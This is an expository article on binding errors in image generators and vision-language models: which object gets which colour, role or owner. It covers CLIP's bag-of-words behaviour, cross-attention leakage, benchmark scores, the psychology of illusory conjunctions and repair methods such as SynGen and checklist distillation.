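# Binding errors in generative models and the limits of stating intent in natural language

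## What binding is and how it goes wrong

Binding is the assignment of a property, role or owner to a particular thing that a sentence names. "A brown dog and a black cat" and "a black dog and a brown cat" contain the same seven words but describe different scenes, because the colours belong to different animals. Two prompts like these, with the same words and different assignments, form a minimal pair. Generative models, which produce images, text or actions from a written request, sometimes make binding errors, where the output contains the things and properties that the user asked for but at least one of them is wrongly assigned. For example, a user asks for a brown dog and a black cat, and the picture shows a black dog and a brown cat.

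Attribute binding determines which object has which colour, material, shape, size or pattern. *FineGRAIN* (2025), which catalogues image generators' failures, lists colour, shape and texture as separate problems. One of its test prompts describes a marble boat on a sea of sandpaper, and the error to check for is a sandpaper hull. Relational binding determines which object fills which place in a relation, such as who chases whom or what stands to the left of what. Possessive binding determines which part, object or relative belongs to whom, as in "the girl's dog" or "its tail". Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), a critique of neural networks as models of the mind, contrasts a possessive minimal pair in which Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat or Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's.

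### The systems involved

A text-to-image model produces an image from a written prompt. Many of these models use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt at each step, until a picture is left. In *Visual Generation in the New Era*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe current systems such as Nano Banana and GPT-Image as much better than their predecessors at following long prompts, lettering and editing existing pictures, but still weak at spatial reasoning and at keeping a character consistent across pictures.

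The text encoder is the part of an image generator that turns the prompt into numbers. *CoBind* (Chen, Caldwell and colleagues, 2026) writes this step as c = E(P), where P is the prompt, E the encoder and c the resulting numbers. The network that removes the noise receives only c, so an assignment that is missing from c can reach the picture only by luck or because it is the usual one. One widely used encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors. In some products a language model first expands or rephrases the user's prompt, so P is no longer exactly what the user wrote.

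A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, describes the usual construction. A vision encoder turns patches of the image into vectors, a connector converts those vectors into a form that a language model can process, and the language model generates the answer. No component in this chain has the specific job of tying a colour to its object. That matters because researchers often use vision-language models to judge whether a generated image fits its prompt, and the judge can make the same kind of mistake as the generator. (Some authors use the term for image generators too. The narrower sense keeps the generator and its judge apart.)

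### Omission, swap, leakage and role reversal

*TILT* (2026), which proposes a method for making image generators follow prompts with several objects, includes typical examples of failure. For "a photo of a bus below a toothbrush", the model left out the toothbrush. This is an omission, not strictly a binding error, because a missing object cannot have the wrong property. But an omission can hide a binding error. For "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave", the model drew a green bus and a purple bus, leaving out the microwave and applying its colour to a second bus.

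In a swap, two things exchange their properties or roles. For example, the prompt "a brown banana and a green bear" produced a green banana and a brown bear. In leakage, a property meant for one thing also appears on another. *TILT* reports a purple train in a picture that should have shown a red train and a purple bear, which is leakage if the bear was also purple and a swap if it was red. Leakage can also occur when the prompt contains no adjectives. One picture of "a horse and a giraffe" contained an animal with a horse's body and a giraffe's coat.

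In role reversal, the two things in a relation swap roles. A model asked for a red cube to the left of a blue sphere may draw both objects in the right colours but put the sphere on the left. Chodavarapu gives the example "the pants are wearing the man".

### When the fault lies elsewhere

An output contains a binding error only if the sentence has one correct reading and the output matches a different one. Many disappointing outputs are therefore not binding errors.

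An ambiguous prompt has more than one correct reading. In "a bat and a baseball fly through the air", the bat may be an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and only the user knows which one they meant. *Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) uses this prompt to show that the image generator Stable Diffusion sometimes draws both.

Other prompts are underspecified, meaning they leave open something the user cares about. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of the prompt "a horse", for which a model may regularly draw a horse with a rider. A user who wanted a riderless horse has reason to be annoyed, but the picture doesn't contradict the prompt.

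Missing knowledge is a different kind of failure. Suppose the prompt is "a deciduous conifer beside a red barn" and the generator draws a spruce, which is evergreen. The barn is red and in the right place, so the problem is vocabulary. Fodor and Pylyshyn use the same phrase to illustrate that people learn words piecemeal, since someone can know what "cat" refers to without knowing what "deciduous conifer" refers to.

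Simpler prompts help to tell these cases apart. If a generator can draw a brown dog alone and a black cat alone, and gets the colours wrong only when the two appear together, it does not lack the concepts. Habit is harder to rule out. If a model is asked for a brown banana and a green bear and swaps the colours, it draws a green banana and a brown bear, both of which are far more common in photographs than what the user requested. The model may have lost the assignment of colours to objects, or it may have kept the assignment but drawn the more familiar combinations anyway. One picture cannot show which happened, but testing the other half of the minimal pair, "a green banana and a brown bear", can help. A model that follows habit will get this prompt right nearly every time, whereas a model that has lost the assignment and is guessing will get it wrong about half the time.

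### How much the words alone leave out

Suppose a reader keeps only the set of words in a prompt, and the prompt gives n objects and n distinct properties, one for each object. The first object could have any of the n properties, the second any of the remaining n − 1, and so on, which makes n × (n − 1) × … × 1 = n! possible assignments. The set of words gives no reason to prefer one assignment over another, so the reader guesses the whole assignment correctly 1 time in n!. It lacks log₂(n!) bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

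| Objects | Possible assignments | Chance that all are right | Missing information | Average share of properties in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 50% |
| 3 | 6 | 1 in 6 | 2.58 bits | 33% |
| 4 | 24 | 1 in 24 | 4.58 bits | 25% |
| 5 | 120 | 1 in 120 | 6.91 bits | 20% |

The last column falls much more slowly than the chance of a perfect result. Each object has a 1 in n chance of receiving its own property, so random assignment puts one property in the right place on average, however many objects there are. The choice of score therefore matters. Evaluators commonly split a prompt into atoms, which are single checkable elements (an object, an attribute, a count or a relation). A picture of two animals in two colours has four atoms. A generator that always draws both animals but assigns the colours at random gets three of the four right on average, or 75%,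 with no binding ability. Its prompt-level accuracy, the share of outputs in which every atom is right, would be 50%. With four animals in four colours, the two figures are 62.5% and about 4%.

Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proves the corresponding result for CLIP-like systems. (Lo's own "atom" is narrower, an object paired with its attribute.) Such a system scores a caption by the inner product of an image vector i and a caption vector t. Let s be a scene, c(s) its caption, and σs the same scene after two objects have exchanged attributes. The binding margin is

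M(s) = ⟨i(s), t(c(s)) − t(c(σs))⟩,

and the system prefers the correct caption only when M(s) is above zero. If t depends only on which words occur in the caption, then "a red car and a blue dog" and "a blue car and a red dog" have identical vectors. The difference in the formula is zero, and so is the margin for every image. Accuracy on the pair is then chance, and a better image encoder cannot change that. Actual text encoders do register word order to some extent, so this is the worst case. Lo also proves that vectors which preserve the assignment exist, so there is no general theorem that systems of this design must fail.

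*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers a measure for the cases in between. F records which features are present in a scene (brown, black, dog, cat), O records which whole objects are present (brown dog, black cat), and Z is a model's internal representation. I(O; Z | F) is the number of bits of information that Z carries about the objects beyond what the list of features provides. In the example with n objects, its maximum is log₂(n!), and a reader that keeps only the words scores zero. Huang and colleagues applied the measure to vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. In scenes with several objects, the single vector that summarises the image held less than half of the binding information, while the full set of patch vectors held almost all of it.

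All of this assumes that every assignment is equally likely beforehand, which is seldom true of ordinary requests. If general knowledge makes one of two assignments 95% likely, the missing information falls from 1 bit to about 0.29 bits. In Chodavarapu's experiments, six vision-language models answered 500 three-option questions about which thing in a photograph wears, holds or is part of which. With a plain gray image in place of the photograph, they still answered between 66% and 95% correctly, against a chance level of 33%. Many of the questions could be answered from general knowledge, such as the fact that men wear pants. Correct outputs on ordinary requests are therefore weak evidence of binding, and failures to bind will show up on unusual requests.

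### Illusory conjunctions and the structure of thought

The idea of binding came from the study of human vision. In *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed that the visual system first analyses features such as colour and shape separately, and that attention then joins them. On this theory, viewers must attend to each object in turn when they need more than one feature to tell the objects apart. If attention is overloaded or the scene is shown too briefly, the features may be joined wrongly. Treisman and Schmidt named these errors illusory conjunctions in a 1982 paper, reprinted as *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (2012). Their example is someone who looks at a vase of flowers and sees a green rose, a red vase and grey leaves.

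In one task described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Mind in a Bind*, people concentrate on black digits on either side of three coloured letters, and some then report a coloured digit or a black letter. Simple misperception does not explain such reports well. According to *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres*, viewers briefly shown blue As and red Bs report a red A or a blue B more often than a green A. They detect the features that were shown but combine them wrongly. Why this happens in people is still debated. Rosenholtz (2020), in *Demystifying visual awareness*, argues that many of the failures Treisman's theory attributes to attention come from the coarse encoding of peripheral vision and from a limit on how complex a visual decision can be.

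Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in machines. They asked four models of that year, including GPT-4o, whether an image contained a particular target. The models found a green circle among red circles with perfect accuracy, with up to 50 distractors. For a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was near 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as their number grew. Newer models have replaced these four, so the percentages matter less now than the contrast between the tasks, which the number of objects alone cannot explain. The models had trouble when objects shared features, and *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) finds the same interference inside a more recent model.

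Fodor and Pylyshyn approached the problem through language. Suppose a mind stores the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally as a set of features: John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary yields the same set. Four people can fill the four places around two verbs in 24 ways, and the role labels reduce these to four by marking who acts and who is acted on. Picking the right one of those four takes two more bits of information. One could add finer features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", but Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that the mind would then need about as many features as the language has sentences. They conclude that thoughts must have parts that combine by rule, as sentences do.

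They also argue from what they call systematicity. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". An animal that could represent a relation in only one direction would be, in their phrase, "aRb sighted but bRa blind", and they were willing to bet that animals are not generally like that. An image generator that could draw a dog chasing a cat but not a cat chasing a dog would have this limitation.

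Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded from this that the mind is not a neural network, except perhaps in the sense that a network could implement a system of structured symbols. Their point about sets of features still holds because it is a matter of counting, but their conclusion now seems too strong as a claim about what networks can learn. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found that vision-language models develop something like symbols on their own, in the form of internal indices that mark an object by its position, regardless of what the object is. They traced binding errors directly to failures of these indices. The models therefore have a mechanism for binding, but it is unreliable.

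### Errors that give no sign of themselves

Treisman and Schmidt say that people are seldom aware of making these errors. A later experiment, *The eye that binds*, supports this. Participants reported two letters, usually starting with the left one, and were more confident about that letter. Yet they made wrong combinations more often on the left, which suggests that they misperceived the letters and were not just guessing when unsure.

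The counterpart in machines is silent misinterpretation, in which a system acts on a wrong reading and gives no sign of doubt or error. An image generator returns a finished picture whether or not the dog is the right colour. With an image, the user can at least see that the dog is black and try other wording. Changing the wording in response to how a model behaves is called prompt adaptation, and it depends on someone noticing the error.

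Binding errors are harder to notice when the output is an action. Someone tells a software agent to delete the draft and send the final report, and the agent sends the draft and deletes the final report. The agent has performed both requested actions and acted on both documents, so a confirmation that reads "one report sent, one deleted" would be true whether or not it had swapped the documents.

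## How image generators lose track of what belongs to what

An image generator given the prompt "a brown dog and a black cat" can lose track of which colour belongs to which animal. This can happen in the text encoder, in cross-attention (the operation through which the image network reads the encoder's output), or in the first denoising steps, which settle roughly where each animal will be. Researchers at first blamed mainly the encoder, but experiments since 2025 suggest that the encoder often does record the pairing and that later parts of the system fail to use it.

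### The text encoder

Early versions of Stable Diffusion used the text half of CLIP as their encoder, and most research on lost assignments starts there. A group at OpenAI trained CLIP in 2021 on images from the web and their captions, in batches of N pairs. Let iₖ and tₖ be the vectors, scaled to length one, for the k-th image and the k-th caption. Training adjusts both encoders to lower the loss

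L = −(1/2N) Σₖ [ log( exp(iₖ·tₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(iₖ·tⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(iₖ·tₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(iⱼ·tₖ/τ) ) ].

The first logarithm measures how well the model picks the right caption for image k from all N captions, and the second measures how well it picks the right image for caption k. τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect these scores. This kind of objective is called contrastive because it pulls matching pairs together and pushes all other pairs apart.

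A text encoder trained to match images with captions seldom needs word order to pick the right caption from a batch. If one photograph shows a brown dog and a black cat, the other captions probably describe things like sailing boats, birthday cakes and football matches, so the encoder can find the right caption from the words "brown", "dog", "black" and "cat" alone. Word order helps only if the same batch also contains a black dog and a brown cat, and even then it helps very little. An encoder that ignores order gives those two captions the same vector, so it can do no better than split the probability evenly between them, which gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for each of the two pairs. In a batch of 1,000 pairs, this raises the average loss by about 0.0014. Guessing at random over the whole batch would give an average loss of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9.

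Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, confirmed that this shortcut works. They shuffled the words of the captions in two standard datasets, or cut the images into pieces and shuffled those, and most models matched images to captions almost as well as before. They then built a test on which the shortcut fails. Each of its 28,748 attribute cases combines a photograph with a correct caption and a caption whose attributes have changed places, so that a crouched cat beside an open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door. CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Two other models of the period, BLIP and X-VLM, scored 88% and 87%, so the weakness was not universal even then. (Some of the swapped captions are also absurd, and a model can reject an open cat without looking closely at the picture.)

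Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, tested text encoders alone by training a decoder to reconstruct captions from the single vector that an encoder produces for each one. The captions ranged from a single object to several interacting objects. CLIP's text encoder fell short on captions that associate attributes with objects, and some encoders in the study did significantly better than others.

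The contrastive objective seems to be at least part of the cause. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2023) found that models trained contrastively tend to treat their input as a bag of concepts, even when they were also trained to predict the next word. A model trained only to predict the next word showed little or no sign of this.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) shows that CLIP's encoders mostly keep the information about which attribute belongs to which object, although earlier results suggested that they discard it. The researchers first repeated the usual test on computer-generated scenes with two objects, and CLIP preferred the correct caption to the swapped one only 50% to 56% of the time. They then froze both encoders and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a single vector as input, to identify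 the colour of a particular object. The test scenes used combinations of object and colour absent from the probes' training data. On one set of scenes, with eight possible colours, the probes were right 96% of the time from image vectors and 100% of the time from text vectors.

Probes can succeed for reasons other than binding, so Koishigarina and colleagues trained control encoders that had to register which attributes were present but not which object had them. Probes on these vectors still scored 66% for images and 85% for text. The evidence of binding in text is therefore the difference between 85% and 100%, which is much smaller than the difference between guessing and 100%.

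If both encoders keep the assignment, the fault must lie in how CLIP compares their vectors. Koishigarina and colleagues changed the comparison from ⟨i, t⟩ to ⟨i, At⟩ and trained only the matrix A, with swapped captions as the wrong answers. Accuracy on the swap test rose to between 94% and 97%. A fixed matrix cannot add information that a caption's vector lacks, so the assignment must already have been in the caption's vector, stored in a way that did not line up with the image vectors. The gain was smaller on real photographs, where accuracy on the attribute test of Yuksekgonul and colleagues rose from 63% to 69%.

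Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*. Without changing the encoders, they greatly improved performance by matching regions of the image to segments of the caption, instead of comparing one vector for the whole image with one for the whole caption.

These results are compatible with those of Kamath and colleagues. Rebuilding a caption exactly requires every word, while a probe only has to pick one colour out of eight in a simple, repetitive description, so a vector can contain enough information for the probe to succeed but too little to rebuild the caption.

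Stable Diffusion reads the whole sequence of vectors that CLIP's text encoder produces, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). CLIP derives its single caption vector from one of these, so the sequence contains at least as much information about the assignment as the probes found. Image generators also never make the comparison at which CLIP fails, so CLIP's poor matching doesn't prove that a generator lacks the information it needs.

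The matching failure does direct harm when people use CLIP to score pictures. In *Evaluating Attribute Confusion in Fashion Text-to-Image Generation*, Liu, Girella and colleagues (2025) swapped the attributes in descriptions of outfits, turning a dotted dress and a striped shirt into a striped dress and a dotted shirt. CLIPScore, which rates pictures by CLIP similarity, gave the wrong description the higher score in 46.1% of cases. VQAScore, which is based on a vision-language model's answers to questions about the picture, did so in 4.6%. The test was probably small, since all the published percentages fit a set of 65 cases, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance.

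### Cross-attention

Inside the generator, the unfinished picture is a grid of patches. At each denoising step, cross-attention computes how much each patch should take from each token. Chen and colleagues give the standard formula for these weights:

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d).

Q contains one query vector for each patch, computed from the current state of the picture. K contains one key vector for each token, computed from the text encoding, and d is the number of entries in each of these vectors. The softmax turns the scores at each patch into positive weights that sum to 1. Each token also has a value vector vₖ, and patch u receives the weighted sum Σₖ A(u,k)vₖ. The weights for one token, laid out over the grid, form its attention map, which indicates where in the picture the token has influence.

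This formula does not tie the map of "brown" to the map of "dog", so the network has to learn that connection in training, from clues such as any trace of "brown" that the encoder left in the vector for "dog". Suppose a patch in the middle of the cat has scores of 2 for "cat", 1 for "black", 1 for "brown" and 0 for "dog". The weights are then 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. The patch takes as much from "brown" as from "black", so the cat may come out brown, black or a mixture. This leakage occurs because the maps of the two colours overlap. If the score for "brown" were −2 instead, its weight would be only about 0.01. If "brown" outweighs "black" on the cat and "black" outweighs "brown" on the dog, the colours swap.

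Strong attention to a word does not prevent binding errors. Chen and colleagues measure the overlap between an attribute and an object as the share of the attribute's total attention that falls inside the object's region. If 60% of the attention for "brown" falls on the dog and 40% on the cat, the dog's share is 0.6, and doubling the attention everywhere would not change it. Two objects of the same kind are harder still. For "a red dog and a blue dog", Chen and colleagues expect the two dogs' attention maps to merge early on, leaving no separate regions for the colours to attach to.

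Leakage can also come from the text vectors themselves. CLIP's text encoder reads from left to right, so its vector for "cat" may already contain something of "brown" and "dog". Even if the attention maps do not overlap at all, the cat's patches would then receive a little brown along with "cat". (This is also one reason why the order in which a prompt mentions things can matter.)

Many newer generators replace separate cross-attention with a single sequence of text tokens and image patches, in which every element can attend to the others. They use the same softmax, so words still compete for influence over each patch.

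### The layout

The noise at the start of denoising hides fine detail more than broad shapes, so the network can settle large areas of colour and shadow in the first steps, while fur and whiskers come last. Early errors tend to persist because the queries depend on the picture so far. Once an area looks slightly like a brown cat, its queries match "brown" and "cat" better, and the next step makes it look more like one.

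This account is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Chen and colleagues base their method on the idea that the generator settles positions first, then attributes, then detail, but they describe the measurements that would confirm this order only as what they expect to observe.

Two other studies offer indirect support. In *FoLA*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with BAGEL, an open model that both interprets and generates images. They took 112 failed pictures in which BAGEL could identify the mistake when asked, and regenerated them from the same noise with stronger guidance, which pushes each step harder towards the prompt. This fixed only two of them (1.8%). Zhai and colleagues conclude that such failures need a different composition, which stronger guidance does not provide.

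Park and Han (2026), in *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models*, added a layout signal at different depths of a network during training. The score for object positions was 41.6 when the signal entered at the first layer, and it fell steadily to 39.5 at the deepest layer they tried. Without the signal, it was 38.3. This suggests that the network determines the layout early in each pass, but it doesn't show whether this happens in the early denoising steps. Each figure comes from a single training run.

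### What newer generators changed

Developers have changed all of these parts since the first versions of Stable Diffusion. Many replaced or supplemented CLIP's text encoder with a language model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues speculated in 2022 that Google's generator Imagen did better on compositional tests because it used T5, a language model. Kamath and colleagues found that some text encoders work significantly better than others, which fits this idea, but their finding concerns what a text vector contains, not what a generator draws.

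Developers also rewrote their training captions. A caption from the web might read only "our new family members", and a generator cannot learn from it which colour belongs to which animal. A vision-language model can relabel the same photograph as a brown dog lying beside a black cat. Wu and colleagues list this relabelling among the main sources of recent progress, along with further training on human preferences and learned reward scores. Developers usually made these changes together, so we cannot tell from the scores of finished models how much each one contributed.

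The third change is the unified multimodal model, a single system that both interprets and generates images. BAGEL, for example, has one branch for each task, and the branches exchange information through shared attention. GenEval is a benchmark of 553 short prompts with automatic checks. The GenEval scores that Zhai and colleagues collected do not show that unification is enough to prevent binding errors, although a model that can tell a brown dog from a black one in a photograph might be expected to draw the right one too.

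| Model | Two objects present | One object's colour | Two objects' colours | Expected for two colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 98 | 93 | 77 | 85 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 96 | 84 | 65 | 68 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 99 | 93 | 78 | 86 |
| Qwen-Image | 92 | 88 | 77 | 71 |
| TUNA (unified) | 97 | 91 | 83 | 80 |
| BAGEL (unified) | 92.4 | 86.7 | 60.5 | 69 |

TUNA has the best score for two colours and BAGEL the worst, and both are unified models. The last column is a rough estimate of what each model would score if a second object caused no extra colour errors, calculated by multiplying the score for two objects by the square of the score for one colour. GPT Image 2, FLUX.2-dev and BAGEL fall eight or nine points short of this estimate, which is the kind of loss binding errors would cause. Nano Banana 2 is close to its estimate, and Qwen-Image and TUNA exceed theirs. Much of what the benchmark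 counts as failure with two colours may therefore be ordinary failure to colour an object as asked, or mistakes by the automatic judge.

Small differences between models' scores mean little here because developers test under different conditions. BAGEL, for example, scored 82.0 overall in its own paper but 77.4 when Zhai and colleagues reproduced the test.

Unified models are useful for diagnosis because researchers can ask them about their own pictures. Zhai and colleagues gave BAGEL's understanding branch each requirement as a statement to confirm or deny. The branch correctly denied a failed requirement in 48% of 233 failed pictures, and wrongly denied only 1.2% of the requirements that the pictures met.

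Park and Han found a similar gap in four unified models. As prompts grew from three elements to ten, the scores for generated pictures dropped almost to zero. But when the models were shown correct pictures for the same prompts, they answered questions about them nearly as well for long prompts as for short ones. Answering a question about a finished picture is easier than drawing it, and Park and Han warn against comparing the two scores directly. Still, the results make it unlikely that these models fail because they cannot represent the combinations at all.

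### Repairs as tests of the cause

A repair that changes only one part of a generator also tests whether that part caused the error. Attend-and-Excite and SynGen, two methods from 2023, adjust the unfinished picture during denoising and leave the trained network unchanged. Attend-and-Excite strengthens the attention maps of the main nouns so that no object goes missing. It does not specify which colour belongs to which noun, so it mainly tests whether neglecting a word causes omissions. SynGen parses the prompt and pushes each adjective's attention map towards that of its noun, which directly tests whether misplaced maps cause binding errors.

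*CoBind* (Chen et al., 2026) combines both ideas with their timetable. It raises the share of an attribute's attention on the correct object and lowers the share on the others. The paper gives scores for CoBind, Attend-and-Excite and SynGen, but it states that the exact improvements "will be added after the experiments are completed", so the scores are not evidence for or against any of the three methods.

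Zhai and colleagues did complete their experiments, and their method tests whether the generator ignores information that it already has. For each training prompt, another AI model wrote a checklist of three to five requirements that a generator was likely to miss. A fine-tuned copy of BAGEL, the teacher, then predicted how to change the unfinished picture at a given step, once from the prompt alone (vₒ) and once from the prompt and checklist together (v_T). The difference v_T − vₒ is the effect of the checklist. A second copy, the student, learned to match

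v* = v_T + (v_T − vₒ),

which exaggerates that effect, although the student never received the checklist. Training adjusted a small add-on to the generator and a component that writes eight extra vectors from the prompt before denoising begins.

BAGEL's score for two objects' colours rose from 60.5 to 79.5, and its score for positions rose from 48.5 to 71.0. Of the 19 points gained on colours, 5.5 came from ordinary fine-tuning on pictures from a stronger generator and 13.5 came from learning the checklist's effect.

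The fine-tuned BAGEL scored 79.8 on GenEval overall without a checklist, 84.1 with a checklist that BAGEL had written for each prompt, and 83.8 with one fixed sentence added after every prompt. The fixed sentence contains no details specific to a prompt, such as the color of a dog, yet it helped almost as much as the checklists. This suggests that the generator probably had most of the information it needed but gave it too little weight.

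Another possible explanation is that this copy of BAGEL learned to treat any additional sentence as a signal to follow the prompt closely, because 70% of its fine-tuning prompts came with checklists. Zhai and colleagues also tested only one model and relied on automatic judges, and their method turned 4.7% of the fine-tuned BAGEL's correct pictures into incorrect ones.

They also trained the extra vectors to resemble BAGEL's internal representation of the checklist, rather than to reproduce the checklist's effect. The vectors reached a cosine similarity of 0.96 with that representation, where 1 means the same direction, but the scores barely changed. CLIP's text vectors similarly contain information about which attribute belongs to which object. CLIP doesn't use that information when it compares text with images, so finding information in a representation does not show that the next part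 of the system uses it.

Park and Han tested whether generators need help with where each phrase belongs. Their method uses the part of a unified model that interprets images to find the region of a training picture that matches each phrase, such as "a checkered car". Training then rewards the generator for making its version of each region resemble the original and differ from the regions of other phrases. The method also gives the generator a rough map of which phrase belongs in which region, then gradually withdraws it so that the finished model works from the prompt alone.

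Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, the method raised the GenEval 2 score from 13.0 to 16.1 for the BLIP-3o 4B model and from 26.5 to 27.3 for BAGEL, averaged over three training runs. GenEval 2 combines the scores for a prompt's atoms in a geometric mean, so one failed atom lowers the whole score.

Park and Han then varied the map. BLIP-3o 4B scored 16.05 with a correct map, 15.48 with no map, 15.37 with a uniform map that had no layout, and 14.69 with a map that assigned phrases to the wrong regions. If the benefit came just from extra input, the wrong map should have helped too. The differences are small and come from single runs, but their order is consistent with the pairing of phrases and regions mattering.

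However, the method did little for attributes. In another single-run comparison, BLIP-3o 4B's attribute score rose only from 53.6 to 54.3, while its position score rose from 36.3 to 41.6 and its count score from 31.4 to 37.3. Information about where each phrase belongs helps a generator place and count objects, but errors in colour and material seem to have some further cause, at least in this model.

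### Interference between objects

Campbell and colleagues offer a more general explanation, in which binding errors in both vision-language models and generators are a side effect of a useful way of representing objects. A network can either reserve a separate code for every combination, such as "brown dog", or reuse one code for "brown" and another for "dog". With 10 colours and 100 kinds of object, the first scheme needs 1,000 codes and the second only 110. The second also generalises better, because whatever the network learns about brown applies to every brown thing. But when two objects appear together, they activate the same set of codes, and the objects interfere with each other unless the network has another way to track which codes belong together.

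The account predicts that errors depend on which features objects share, as well as how many objects there are. To test this, Campbell and colleagues counted feature triplets, sets of three objects in which one pair shares one feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet. Their features can recombine into a yellow X, which is not in the scene.

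Four vision-language models described scenes of 8 to 15 objects. Four image generators, including DALL-E 3, drew similar scenes of everyday objects, and people checked the images. Both kinds of model made the most errors on the scenes with the most triplets. The generators' errors may have another explanation, though, because a prompt with many triplets repeats words. Two occurrences of "green" may cause errors in the text encoder or cross-attention before the picture contains any objects.

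Campbell and colleagues ran a more direct test by separating the objects, but only on vision-language models. They showed the models pairs of coloured shapes, either together in one image or in separate images. GPT-4v identified all the features correctly in 85% of cases when the pairs shared an image and in 100% when they did not. Separating the pairs raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the relations within them from 88% to 98%. The shapes were the same in both conditions, so the errors came at least partly from having to process them together.

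Koishigarina and colleagues later repeated the 2024 study's search task, in which the target shares each of its features with other objects, using CLIP's image encoder alone. With up to 35 objects in the image, a simple classifier used the image vector to judge whether the target was present, and it was right more than 80% of the time. An open model that uses a CLIP image encoder had done very poorly on this task in the earlier study, so at least some of its errors arose after the encoder.

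Some interference remained, however. When Koishigarina and colleagues probed for the colours of individual objects, accuracy from image vectors fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes, while accuracy from text vectors stayed above 80%. They suggest that text keeps objects in separate tokens, whereas an image encoder has to disentangle them. Assouel and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 study, amend the account further. They found that vision-language models use position-based indices to keep objects apart, so objects interfere when those indices fail.

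Campbell and colleagues also predicted that training a model on scenes with many objects would reduce its binding errors only if the model lost its reusable codes and so generalised less well. The matrix that Koishigarina and colleagues added to CLIP is a partial test of this prediction. It made CLIP worse at classifying single objects, which is the kind of loss predicted, but only slightly, and the encoders kept all their reusable codes because the matrix changed only the comparison between them.

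## Attributes: which object gets which property

In 2022, an image generator could easily apply one colour word in a prompt to two objects. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for "a fish and a gold ingot" twelve times, and every picture contained a golden fish. When the prompt was "a fish and an ingot", no golden fish appeared. Across six such pairs of prompts, the property appeared on the wrong object in 97.2% of pictures, compared with 15.2% for the control prompts.

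Nouns leaked as well. "A zebra and a street" produced a zebra crossing in 10 of 12 pictures, while "a zebra and a gravel street" never did. The leaking word did not have to be in the prompt. A request for a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site produced both kinds of crane, and the construction crane disappeared when the prompt said only "a bird". So at least some leakage seems to work through meanings rather than words.

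Rassin and colleagues chose prompts that would provoke the fault, so their rates don't measure how often an ordinary user would have encountered it. They saw less leakage in Stable Diffusion but suspected this was because it often failed to follow the prompt; the word "gold" can't leak onto the fish if it has no effect on the image.

Leakage still occurs in later models. *Follow the Flow* (Kaplan, Toker and colleagues, 2025), which mainly studies FLUX-schnell, an open model from 2024, describes similar errors. A prompt for a zebra standing beside a city bus station produced a zebra crossing instead of the animal, and a prompt about bats flying around a baseball stadium produced baseball bats.

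These errors concern the meaning of a word and can arise in the text encoder, whereas the model probably attaches a colour to its object later, inside the image network. Kaplan and colleagues had FLUX-schnell draw pictures from the encoded vector of one word at a time. The picture drawn from the vector for "dog" in "a green dog" showed no green, and 89% of 15,950 pairs of items showed no influence of one item on the other. Among the exceptions, those that misled the model typically involved words with two meanings.

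### Colour, texture and shape

*Infinity and Beyond* (Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues, 2025) compared six open generators on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with separate prompts for colour, texture and shape. An automatic judge scores each picture from 0 to 1, and the figures below are averages over four runs.

| Generator | Released | Text encoder | Colour | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
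| SDXL | 2023 | CLIP | 0.593 | 0.519 | 0.466 |
| PixArt-α | 2023 | T5 | 0.407 | 0.444 | 0.367 |
| FLUX-dev | 2024 | CLIP and T5 | 0.746 | 0.644 | 0.482 |
| FLUX-schnell | 2024 | CLIP and T5 | 0.725 | 0.683 | 0.559 |
| Infinity-2B | 2024 | T5 | 0.741 | 0.636 | 0.480 |
| Infinity-8B | 2025 | T5 | 0.827 | 0.753 | 0.604 |

Every model scores lowest on shape. Infinity-8B, which builds a picture from coarse to fine instead of removing noise, scores about as high on shape as SDXL did on colour two years earlier. Replacing CLIP with a language model does not always cure binding errors. PixArt-α encodes prompts with T5 and still has the worst colour score, although it is also much the smallest of the six models.

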